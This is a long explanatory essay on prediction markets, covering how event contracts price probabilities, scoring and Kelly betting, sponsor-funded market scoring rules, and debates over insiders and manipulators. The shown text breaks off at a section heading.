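# Prediction Markets as a Source of Forecasts: The Case for Rewarding Skill, and How Insiders and Manipulators Get in the Way

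## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen. These are usually event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, normally $1, if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Because the payout is all or nothing, people read the price as a probability, with 40 cents on a $1 contract representing a 40% chance. The events range from elections and interest rates to football matches and the price of Bitcoin. Anyone can look up the prices without trading.

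Economists took an interest in these markets long before the public did. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner could. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued in a statement that prediction markets could greatly improve public and private decisions (Asterisk, 2026). The markets were small then, but they now handle billions of dollars in trades a month, mostly on sport.

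### One contract from listing to resolution

Suppose an exchange lists the contract "A hurricane makes landfall in Florida before October 1". The listing must also name the source that will decide the outcome, here the US National Hurricane Center, and the date trading stops. Nobody owns a contract yet. Contracts are created when two people disagree about the outcome and bet against each other.

Ana thinks a landfall is fairly likely and offers 62 cents for a "Yes", which pays $1 if it happens. Ben thinks it is less likely and offers 38 cents for a "No", which pays $1 if it doesn't. Their offers add up to $1, so the exchange issues Ana a Yes and Ben a No, and holds the dollar for whichever of them turns out to be right. Buying No at 38 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62 cents, so an exchange can show both kinds of offer in a single list.

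That list is the order book. It holds every offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 61 cents and the best offer to sell is 300 contracts at 63 cents. A newcomer who wants Yes at once pays 63. If she wants 500 contracts, she takes those 300 and then pays whatever the next sellers ask, perhaps 64, so her order uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price. Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders or algorithms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the 2-cent gap. Their main risk is adverse selection, the loss they suffer when the people who accept their offers mostly know more than they do. Analysts usually take the midpoint of the two prices, here 62 cents, as the market's probability.

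Then a storm forms in the Gulf, and the price of Yes rises to 80 cents. Ana, who paid $62 for 100 Yes contracts with Ben on the other side of the bet, sells them to Carla for $80 and makes an $18 profit. A week later the hurricane center records a landfall. The exchange declares the outcome to be Yes, a step known as resolution, and pays Carla $100, so she gains $20. Ben loses the $38 he staked.

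### Why 62 cents means 62%, roughly

A contract that pays $1 with probability *p* is worth *p* dollars on average. Someone who puts the chance of landfall at 70% expects to gain 8 cents on each Yes contract she buys at 62 cents, while someone who puts it at 50% expects to gain 12 cents on each No contract at 38 cents. Their orders push the price in opposite directions until the money on the two sides balances. Only a trader who believes the chance is exactly 62% has no reason to buy either contract. New evidence gives somebody a reason to trade again, and the way such trades bring the price closer to the eventual outcome is called price discovery.

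Reading the price as a probability is still an approximation. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that it takes assumptions that need not hold, and the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) repeat this caution in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. Suppose every trader has $100 and stakes all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 62 cents, a Yes buyer gets about 161 contracts and a No buyer about 263. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so 62% of the traders must have bought Yes. We can infer that 62% of traders put the chance above 62%, but not how far any trader's belief is from the price. The average belief of all the traders could be anywhere between about 38% and about 86%.

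Real traders have unequal budgets and their opinions usually cluster, so the gap should normally be far smaller than that. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who also studied the question in 2006, concluded that prices are generally useful estimates of probabilities but sometimes biased.

### Where the winnings come from

In the hurricane trades, Ana gained $18, Carla gained $20 and Ben lost $38. The gains and losses always sum to zero because the exchange pays out exactly what the traders paid in. A company's shareholders can all get richer together from its earnings, but an event contract has no earnings. Macey and Enriques call each contract a side bet, and describe the information in the price as the only thing the market creates.

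Traders as a group lose money after fees. The exchange Kalshi took $18.2 million in fees on one record Saturday in September 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*).

A person who forecasts better than the price can earn only what somebody else gives up. That may be an uninformed trader, whose orders carry no information about the outcome, such as a fan who backs the home team for fun. It may also be a sponsor who wants the forecast enough to pay for it. A shipping company worried about hurricanes, for example, could fund a market maker that expects to lose a few thousand dollars to better-informed traders, and treat the loss as the price of the information. On the large public exchanges, the money comes mostly from other traders. New York City Council investigators reported in November 2026 that individual accounts had highly disproportionate net losses compared with institutional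 ones (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). These losses don't prove that the traders on the other side were skilled, though, and trading records are needed to determine who wins and why.

### Scoring a probability

One outcome says little about whether 62% was a good forecast. There are two standard ways to judge many forecasts together.

A market is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it prices at 70% should happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

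Take two forecasters, Dora and Emil, and three events, of which the first and third happened.

| Event | Outcome | Dora's forecast | Squared gap | Emil's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfall in Florida | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.11 |
| Rate cut in September | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Home team wins | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 2/3 | 0.11 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.07 | | 0.22 |

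Emil is perfectly calibrated, because he gave each event a two-in-three chance and two of the three happened. But his forecasts don't help anyone decide which event to prepare for, and his Brier score is worse as a result. Dora told the events apart. If she had rashly put 95% on the rate cut, that single error would have scored 0.90 and raised her average to 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% throughout.

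The score also encourages forecasters to state their real beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected squared gap is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This makes the score suitable for contests as well as for grading markets.

Three events are far too few to separate skill from luck. A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, so comparisons are fair only between forecasts of the same or closely similar events. Market prices also keep changing, and a price from an hour before the outcome will nearly always look very accurate. The Asterisk analysis dealt with this by scoring prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

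### The platforms and their size

Kalshi, a US exchange launched in July 2021, is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. Polymarket runs two venues. The main one is offshore and outside CFTC regulation, though Americans can reach it with software that disguises their location. It records trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each pseudonymous account. The CFTC does regulate the newer venue, Polymarket US, which handled about $14.77 billion in trades in October 2026, according to TickerTracker data cited in EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

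Manifold is a play-money market where users write the questions. Metaculus is a prediction-poll site, where people state probabilities instead of trading and are scored on accuracy. Over more than ten years it has gathered thousands of forecasts on global risks, health and technology.

The two real-money platforms together traded under $5 billion in September 2025. Their monthly total had reached about $24 billion by the following April, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). By July it was $53 billion, according to Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), also for Pew. The latest figure, for October, is $123.6 billion across prediction markets, more than in all of 2024 and 2025 together. It comes from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz,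 and is reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026).

These totals are notional volume, which counts every contract at its $1 payout whatever the buyer paid, so a contract bought for one cent adds a full dollar. For the 2026 football World Cup, the data company Dune counted $19 billion in notional volume but roughly $7 billion in money handled. Parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, widen the gap much further because they are cheap and rarely win. On Kalshi's record Saturday, long-shot parlays accounted for 38% of the $3 billion in volume but only $4.1 million in stakes. Gouker (2026) reported in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that parlays were involved in about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026. Notional volume is therefore not comparable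 to the $14 billion a month that Americans staked at legal sportsbooks in 2025.

Sport dominates. Pew Research Center's breakdown covers July 2024 to April 2026:

| Share of trading volume | Kalshi | Polymarket (offshore) |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |

The mix of topics people trade on changes with the calendar. Politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume around the 2024 presidential election, before the exchange offered sport. By contrast, the entire 2026 midterm cycle drew $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket combined (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). Kalshi alone traded more than that on its record Saturday.

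In Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus tried to count the questions whose answers might help somebody outside the market. Of about 194,000 questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, 6,797 qualified, with trading of around $466 million a month in early 2026. The criteria were the author's own, and somebody else might use looser ones, but most of the money would still be on sports matches and cryptocurrency prices.

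### Forecasters, insiders and manipulators

Informed traders trade on better information than the price contains, and there are two very different kinds. A skilled forecaster profits repeatedly by using public or lawfully gathered information to estimate probabilities more accurately than the market price. In the hurricane market, this might be a meteorologist who runs public satellite data through her own model. The forecaster can also be a program. In January 2024, FutureSearch, a company that Asterisk's author runs, entered AI forecasters in a play-money market, and they outperformed most of the human traders.

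An insider knows, or nearly knows, the answer because of a position or confidential information that others do not have. In April 2026 federal prosecutors in New York brought the first US criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. They alleged that an Army master sergeant had used classified information about a covert operation to make more than $409,000.

Whether a trader's advantage counts as skill or inside knowledge depends on how the trader got the information. A trader who buys a contract after paying for a private poll knows something nobody else knows, but is still a skilled forecaster. A campaign worker who buys the same contract after seeing the candidate's internal polling is an insider. Their trades could look identical, and Macey and Enriques point out that trading data alone cannot show whether anyone broke a duty.

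A manipulator tries to change the price, the event or its official recording, rather than forecast the event. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of manipulation in a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it began. Large orders for Bitcoin arrived on the biggest cryptocurrency exchange in the last ten seconds before settlement, and its price partly fell back immediately afterwards. From the pattern of profits, the researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, with $8.2 million in gains over about two months, but they could not observe anyone's intent.

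Macey and Enriques distinguish three kinds of manipulation. Trade-based manipulation uses only orders, as when a donor buys a candidate's contracts to make the campaign look healthier than it is. Information-based manipulation spreads false information, such as a forged report of an evacuation order that raises the price of a hurricane contract while the forger sells. Action-based manipulation changes the event or how it is recorded. A referee can do this, and so can an employee of the source that settles the contract. The Bitcoin traders belong in this category because they moved the price that determined their contract's payout.

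An insider's buying pushes the price, and so the published probability, toward the actual outcome. Manipulators use orders or lies to push the price away from it, at least until other traders respond. Someone who changes the event itself moves the outcome toward a bet already made, so the final price may look accurate even though the betting helped produce the result.

The case for prediction markets rests on two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that the money goes to people who forecast well, rather than to insiders, manipulators, or market makers who profit from the gap between buying and selling prices. The second is that the public gets a better probability as a result than it could get from polls, experts, prediction polls or AI forecasters. A market can pay skilled forecasters well on questions that nobody outside it cares about, and it can produce an excellent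 probability because a soldier bet on secret information.

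## Theory: why a market should pay skilled forecasters

The theoretical case starts with *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, in which Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use facts scattered among many people. He meant facts of time and place, such as which cargo ship will sail half empty or which machine stands idle. People can't send such facts to a central planner as statistics, but their trades can convey them through prices. Hayek called the price system a kind of telecommunications. When a source of tin dries up, for example, the price of tin rises and users economise, though few of them know why.

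The information needed for a forecast is often spread among many people. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of seasonal flu. Doctors, laboratory microbiologists, pharmacists and people who are ill each have some of the relevant information, and a contract on the size of the outbreak would let each of them contribute it.

Manufacturers buy tin because they need it, so their knowledge gets into the price as a by-product of ordinary business. But a pharmacist has no need for a flu contract, so she will trade only if something else makes it worthwhile. The market offers her a profit whenever the price is wrong.

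Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that either a prediction market is at least as accurate as the best-known expert, or you can get rich by trading on it. Suppose the election forecaster Nate Silver gives a party a 90% chance, a contract that pays $1 if the party wins costs 30 cents, and Silver has a better record than the market. Anyone can buy the contract and triple their money on average. Buying raises the price, and it stays worthwhile until the price reaches 90 cents. Trading should also keep prices consistent across markets. If a Democratic victory costs 10 cents on one exchange and a Republican victory costs 10 cents on another, a trader who buys both pays 20 cents for a near-certain dollar. People who never trade can then look up one number instead of deciding which expert to trust.

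Alexander also explains that the dilemma holds only when the profit from correcting an error is large enough to be worth the trouble. Prices on a site called Futuur once implied a 25% chance that humans would reach Mars by 2024. The market held only about $100, so correcting the error would have meant tying up money in cryptocurrency for a year to earn about $33. A 4% error on a contract that settles in a year isn't worth correcting either, if stocks return 5%.

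### What an accurate forecast earns

Suppose a trader called Fay gives an event a 60% chance, and she is right. The contract costs 50 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents on each one.

How many should she buy? Betting all of her $1,000 would maximise her expected profit, but she would lose everything the first time the event failed to happen. Betting $5 each time would be safe and would earn her almost nothing. The Kelly stake is the share of a trader's wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. If *p* is her probability and *m* is the price, the stake is

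(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

For Fay this is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. She spends $200 on 400 contracts and ends up with either $1,200 or $800. Because gains and losses compound, the useful measure of her success is the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth, which is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020, or growth of about 2% a bet.

Suppose four traders start with $1,000 each and apply the formula to their own beliefs. They make 100 bets at 50 cents, and exactly 60 of the events happen.

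| Trader's belief | Stake | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% on No | −6.1% | $2.25 |
| 55% | 10% on Yes | +1.5% | $4,500 |
| 60% (correct) | 20% on Yes | +2.0% | $7,490 |
| 80% | 60% on Yes | −8.5% | $0.21 |

The trader who believes 80% is right that the contract is too cheap, but she stakes so much that her 40 losses wipe out the gains from her 60 wins, and she ends up poorer than the trader who bets on the wrong side. Underconfidence costs far less. Over short periods, a market therefore penalizes confident error more reliably than it rewards skill. If the number of wins varies by chance rather than being fixed at 60, Fay still has about an 18% probability of being behind after 100 bets.

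Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that the fastest rate at which a gambler can grow her money at fair odds equals the rate at which she receives information about the outcomes. Fay's 2% is therefore a payment for what she knows beyond the price. The payment shrinks quickly as the error in the price gets smaller. If the true chance were 55% and she knew it, her money would grow by 0.5% a bet, a quarter as much for half the edge. A 2-cent fee on each contract would cut her original 2.0% to 1.3%. We should expect skilled traders to correct large errors quickly and leave many small ones alone.

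### Why influence drifts towards accurate traders

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that if everyone in a market follows Kelly's formula, the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. A trader with twice as much money therefore has twice as much influence.

Each outcome then changes the weights. Suppose the only traders are Fay, who always believes 60%, and Gus, who always believes 40%, and each has $1,000. The first price is 50 cents. If the event happens, Fay has $1,200 and Gus has $800, so the next price is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 cents, although neither has changed their mind. If 12 of the first 20 events happen, Fay then holds 84% of the money and the price is about 57 cents. If 60 of the first 100 happen, she holds 99.97% of the money.

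The arithmetic follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth treated as the probability that this trader is right. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with randomly chosen, fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After 15 rounds, 10 of which ended in Yes, traders who believed the chance of Yes was about two-thirds held the most money.

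They also proved that the market's total log loss can exceed that of its best trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's share of the wealth at the start. A forecaster's log loss on a question is ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability she gave to what actually happened. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the excess is at most 4.6 in total, which is negligible when spread over a thousand questions. Nobody has to know in advance who the best trader is, and the result holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

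This result is strong, but its proof assumes a closed pool without fees, and real exchanges don't meet those conditions. Traders who lose their stake can deposit more money, and winners can withdraw their profits. Many traders also stake less than the full Kelly amount to reduce their risk. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept swinging with recent results.

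Markets also filter out less informed traders without a formula, though more roughly. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, describes how people who realise they know less than the average trader tend to stay away, while people who don't realise it lose money and then leave. How well this works depends on how fast new uninformed traders replace those who leave.

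### Manski's objection and the reply

Charles Manski proved that a price need not equal the average belief, which seems to be a serious problem for this theory. When every trader stakes everything on one side, as in the 62-cent hurricane example, a price of *m* shows only that the average belief lies between *m*² and 2*m* − *m*².

Whether real prices stray that far depends on how people bet. Suppose 60% of traders put the chance at 70%, the other 40% put it at 20%, and all have equal money. Their average belief is 50%. If they bet everything, as in Manski's model, 60% of the money goes on Yes and the price is 60 cents. If they use Kelly's formula, which has them stake more the more they disagree with the price, the price is 50 cents.

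Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz based their reply on the second kind of trader. A person follows Kelly's formula if she values money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. In a market of such people, the price equals the average belief as long as richer traders don't hold systematically different beliefs. Real traders don't meet either condition exactly, so some bias can remain.

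Manski's proof seems more damaging to the idea that a price measures traders' average opinion than to the idea that it is a good forecast. A shipping company wants to know the chance of a hurricane, and the average trader's opinion matters to it only as evidence. If money has moved towards people with good records, an average weighted by wealth may be better evidence than a simple average. But the proof means that theory alone can't show that a price is accurate, so somebody has to check prices against outcomes.

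### Who pays for the research

Fay's profit has to come from someone else's loss, so why would anyone trade with her? Chen and Pennock describe a paradox that Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. If everyone in a market is rational and trades only to make money, nobody should trade, because a person willing to sell to Fay at 50 cents presumably knows something that she doesn't. For trade to happen, someone must have another reason to trade or be mistaken about how much they know.

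In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that prices can't be perfectly efficient when research costs money. If a price already contained everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing, so people would stop doing it, and the price would no longer contain what they used to discover. Prices therefore have to be wrong by enough to repay people for the research that corrects them.

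Suppose it costs Fay $300 to research a question, and uninformed traders will sell her 5,000 contracts before the price moves much. She breaks even if she expects to find an error of 6 cents, so she will skip markets where the likely error is smaller. If uninformed traders would sell her 10,000 contracts, an error of 3 cents is enough. More uninformed money should therefore produce a more accurate price. Macey and Enriques describe the losses of uninformed traders as the subsidy that pays for accuracy. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson calls uninformed traders sheep and informed traders wolves. More sheep attract more wolves, who also do more research.

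*Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) recounts a case from the 2026 Super Bowl that illustrates the subsidy. A 21-year-old flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco and spent hours outside the stadium timing rehearsals of the national anthem with a stopwatch. He reportedly made more than $50,000 by trading on how long the anthem would last. His information was lawful and took effort to collect, so he counts as a skilled forecaster, but hardly anyone outside the market needed to know the anthem's length.

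A weakness in the case for public markets is that the people who read a price pay nothing for it, so they have no say in which questions traders research. Skilled traders instead research the questions that uninformed traders bet on. Hanson concedes this about Kalshi and Polymarket, whose revenue comes mostly from people who trade for fun or to hedge a risk.

### How a sponsor can pay instead

Hanson's solution is to let whoever wants an answer pay for it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out a design in which the sponsor's software takes the other side of every trade. The sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current figure with their own. Once the outcome is known, a trader who changed the figure receives

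*b* × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

A negative result means that the trader pays. The sponsor chooses the number *b*, which sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose *b* is $100 and Fay moves the probability from 50% to 60%. If the event happens, she gains 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $18.2, and if it doesn't, she loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.4) = $22.3. If the chance really is 60%, she expects to gain about $2, and moving the probability to any other figure would not give her a higher expected gain. Most versions present this as an ordinary purchase, in which Fay pays $22.3 for 40.5 Yes contracts. She pays an average of 55 cents each because the price climbs from 50 to 60 cents as she buys.

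Suppose Gus then raises the figure from 60% to 80%. He gains about $28.80 if the event happens and loses about $69.30 if it doesn't. If the true chance is still 60%, he expects to lose about $10.50, and whoever moves the figure back to 60% expects to gain the same amount. The design therefore pays people for correcting the figure and charges them for making it less accurate, even if no sports fans trade.

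For a given outcome, the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last probabilities, because each trader in effect pays off the one before. If nobody reverses Gus's move and the event happens, the sponsor owes Fay and Gus $47.0 between them, the same amount a single trader would have earned for moving the probability straight from 50% to 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor collects $91.6. The sponsor's largest possible loss is 100 × ln 2 = $69.3, however many people trade, and it occurs when traders become certain of the right answer. With *m* possible outcomes, equally likely at the start, the cap is *b* × ln *m*.

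A larger *b* attracts more research and costs the sponsor more. With *b* = 1,000, Fay could gain $182 and the sponsor's loss would be capped at $693. Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* more art than science, since prices jump after a few trades if it is too small and barely move if it is too large. They also note that honest trading is the best policy for someone who trades only once, but a person who can return later may profit from misleading other traders and then correcting them.

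The sponsor's expected loss also resolves the no-trade paradox, because the traders as a group can profit. Inkling Markets, Yahoo! and Microsoft were among the companies that had adopted the rule by 2010. But a sponsor has to care enough about a question to pay for an answer that everyone else may then read for free.

### How pundits, analysts and officials earn their living

Other sources of forecasts tie pay less closely to accuracy. In *Prediction Markets Reward Insider Trading. They Should*, the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon (2026) starts from the fact that we get most of our knowledge from other people, so their reasons for talking matter. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does but has little reason to share what he knows. Licon finds a milder form of this problem in public life. Politicians and bureaucrats can damage their careers by being right too early,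 as Winston Churchill was about Hitler, and they seldom suffer for being wrong along with everyone else. Many politicians who backed the Iraq War faced few consequences. Licon thinks scientists also gain more from agreeing with their colleagues than from being well calibrated.

Hanson finds that company managers often treat what they know as a source of power. They keep their expectations about sales or deadlines to themselves, or reveal them slowly in exchange for something. They also make some decisions mainly to look well informed. In a prediction market, a trader gains from acting on what she knows, without needing to persuade a superior or have a reputation.

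Experts can get feedback and be paid for accuracy outside a market. Weather forecasters get prompt feedback, and a prediction poll can score an expert's probabilities without any trading. A market is more distinctive in that no one has to choose the experts in advance, and they must back their opinions with money.

### The case for welcoming insiders

If the aim is an accurate price, the ideal trader is someone who already knows the answer. Hanson agrees, telling Roytburg (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* that "you want them trading" because the purpose of the market is to inform decisions.

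Macey and Enriques give the most careful version of the argument. Shares finance companies and hold people's savings, so insider trading in them does harm beyond the trade itself. It lets employees take information that their company paid to produce, and it widens the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. Event contracts finance nothing, and few of them concern companies. In their view, a fan who stays away because other traders know too much loses some entertainment, while the price, which is all the market produces, improves. They see the price jump before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize as the market working properly, and the leak, if there was one, as the Nobel institution's problem.

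Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* likewise argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information. Hanson adds that bans can discourage companies from using internal markets. If employees who can see such a market's prices become insiders under securities law, managers will avoid using these markets for the decisions that matter most, such as mergers.

The advocates disagree about trading on secrets. Macey and Enriques would still punish anyone who trades in breach of a duty of confidence, including a soldier who uses classified plans. Licon objects to both the exchanges' bans and the prosecutions. Hanson takes a position in between. He accepts that organisations may use contracts and theft laws to protect their secrets, but he wants the same standard for markets as for journalism. By that logic, a law that forbids officials to trade should also forbid them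 to talk to reporters.

The comparison with journalism is weakest when the timing of a disclosure matters. In the Cato interview, Ryan Bourne raised the worry that Venezuela's government could have seen the price move before the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, and reacted. An editor can hold a story until the soldiers are safe, but nobody makes that choice when an anonymous order moves a price. Hanson replied that governments sometimes stop journalists from publishing too, and that the rules for markets and journalists should match.

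The public benefit can also be small. Roytburg reports that, because of the markets, almost everybody knew a day early that Lady Gaga would be the surprise guest at the Super Bowl. The benefit can be small even on serious questions. In early 2026, Alexander found that news articles about protests in Iran were ignoring a market that gave a 20% chance of the supreme leader's removal. He thought that probability was about as accurate as existing knowledge allowed, but he doubted that such numbers had changed much yet.

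Fay spends $300 on research because uninformed traders will sell to her at the wrong price. An insider who trades first takes that profit without doing any research, and the traders who lose to the insider may not come back. The argument for welcoming insiders is that they improve today's price, but it depends on the assumption that Fay and the people she trades with will keep trading.

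## Theory: how insiders can drive forecasters out

Fay, who correctly gives an event a 60% chance, can trade in two ways. She can accept an offer already in the order book, or she can post her own and wait. Posting usually gets her a better price, but she can't choose who accepts. If she offers to buy Yes contracts at 55 cents, an insider who knows the event won't happen will sell to her, and one who knows it will happen will ignore her offer. She faces the same adverse selection as a market maker, because people accept her offers more often when the trade will lose her money.

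Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) models how a dealer covers his losses to insiders. The dealer posts one price at which he will buy (the bid) and another at which he will sell (the ask), then serves anonymous customers one at a time. Some customers are insiders, and others trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. Competition keeps the dealer's average profit at zero. He loses money to the insiders and earns it back from everyone else by keeping a gap between the two prices, which he would need even if he had no operating costs.

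### Why a five-point edge stops paying

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Fay's next customer is an insider who knows the answer. Uninformed customers are equally likely to buy or sell, so there is a 45% chance that the next customer is an uninformed seller and a 45% chance that it is an uninformed buyer. To break even, Fay must set her bid at the chance of the event *given that somebody has just sold to her*.

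Insiders sell only when the event won't happen, which adds 10% × 40% = 4% to the 45% of cases in which an uninformed customer sells, for a total of 49%. In 45% × 60% = 27% of cases, an uninformed customer sells to her and the event happens. Her break-even bid is therefore 27/49, or about 55 cents.

Insiders buy from her when the event will happen, which adds 10% × 60% = 6% to the 45% of cases in which other traders buy, so somebody buys 51% of the time. Somebody buys and the event happens in 27% + 6% = 33% of cases, so her break-even ask is 33/51, or about 65 cents. With a 20% chance of an insider, the same calculation gives a bid of 24/48, or 50 cents, and an ask of 36/52, or about 69 cents.

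| Chance that the customer is an insider | Break-even bid | Break-even ask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0¢ | 60.0¢ | 0¢ |
| 5% | 57.6¢ | 62.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 10% | 55.1¢ | 64.7¢ | 9.6¢ |
| 20% | 50.0¢ | 69.2¢ | 19.2¢ |
| 30% | 44.7¢ | 73.6¢ | 28.9¢ |

Suppose everyone else puts the chance at 55%, so Fay's research gives her a five-point edge. If she bids 55 cents, she expects to gain 45% × 5 = 2.25 cents per customer from uninformed sellers and lose 4% × 55 = 2.2 cents to insiders, which leaves her with almost nothing. If the chance that a customer is an insider is 20%, she expects to lose 2.4 cents per customer.

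Accepting somebody else's offer doesn't help her, because market makers protect themselves in the same way. A market maker who puts the chance at 55%, and fears a 10% chance that the buyer is an insider, has to ask 60 cents, which is all the contract is worth to Fay.

Glosten and Milgrom point out that the "insiders" in their model could also be people who are good at interpreting public information. So a market maker also expects to lose money to Fay. But if she buys at 55 cents, he loses 5 cents on average, while he loses 45 cents to an insider who buys at that price knowing the event will happen.

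When uninformed traders leave a market because of insiders, the losses of those who stay can grow, which drives out more of them. Suppose a market has 10 insiders and 90 uninformed traders. An uninformed trader who buys and later sells loses roughly the gap between the buying and selling prices, or about 10 cents. If half of the uninformed traders leave because of this loss, insiders make up 18% of those who remain, and the gap grows to more than 17 cents. That gives the others a reason to leave as well. Glosten and Milgrom compare this to George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which buyers' fear of bad used cars drives good cars off the market. In one of their examples, once 30% of customers are insiders, the dealer cannot sell at any price without losing money, so he stops selling. The market then stays shut until the insiders leave or their information comes out in some other way.

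A market collapses this way only if its uninformed traders care about the price. If they will trade at any price, the dealer can always charge enough to cover his losses. A fan who backs her team every week is closer to trading at any price than someone with a passing interest in a central bank's next decision. Insiders may therefore do less harm to markets that people use mainly for fun than to markets on questions where a forecast would be useful.

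### What happens when everyone is careful

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, show that under certain conditions a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop shouldn't bet on it. This result, which underlies the no-trade paradox, is now called the no-trade theorem.

They illustrate this with an even-money bet on whether a hurricane will make landfall. Iris is considering betting that it will, and Hal would take the other side. A forecasting office has produced one of five possible clues. Both know how often each clue occurs and what it implies, but each has different, incomplete information about which one the office produced.

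| Clue | How often it occurs | Chance of landfall | What Iris learns | What Hal learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The clue is 3. Iris knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of landfall at two-thirds and likes the bet. Hal knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance at one-third and likes the bet too. If they think no further, they bet.

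But suppose Iris considers when Hal would agree. He would refuse if he saw clue 1. So if she had learned "1 or 2" and he agreed, the clue would have to be 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. She should also refuse on clue 5. Hal can work this out. If he had learned "4 or 5" and Iris agreed, the clue would have to be 4, which is bad for him, so he should refuse. Iris now knows that Hal will agree only if the clue is 3, when the chance of landfall is exactly 50% and the bet is worth nothing. Any fee or dislike of risk is then enough to stop her from betting.

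The theorem assumes that traders already hold what suits them, so nobody needs insurance or cash. It also assumes that they agree on how to interpret evidence, and that everyone knows everyone else reasons this carefully. Real traders rarely fit these assumptions. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) also objects that the theorem assumes traders can calculate the final price, and so leaves out how their information gets into it.

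The theorem is more useful as a description of where a market is heading when its uninformed traders leave. Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024). They divide traders into savers, who want their wealth to grow; gamblers, who want excitement; and "sharps", who want to profit from better analysis. Event contracts offer savers nothing, because the gains and losses sum to zero. Most serious questions attract few gamblers either, so sharps mostly face other sharps. Each worries that the others know more, so they trade little.

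Whitaker and Mazlish expected these markets to stay small, and were wrong. As Richard Hanania argues in a 2026 essay, gamblers like a wide range of quick bets, but there is still little betting on the fundamental questions that interested intellectuals. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, written after the soldier's arrest in April 2026, warned that scandals might cause ordinary traders to desert the platforms. Total trading has since risen several-fold, so there is no sign that traders are leaving en masse. But most of that growth is in sport, so we can't tell from it how many people have stopped trading on military or diplomatic questions.

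### When insiders make the price less accurate

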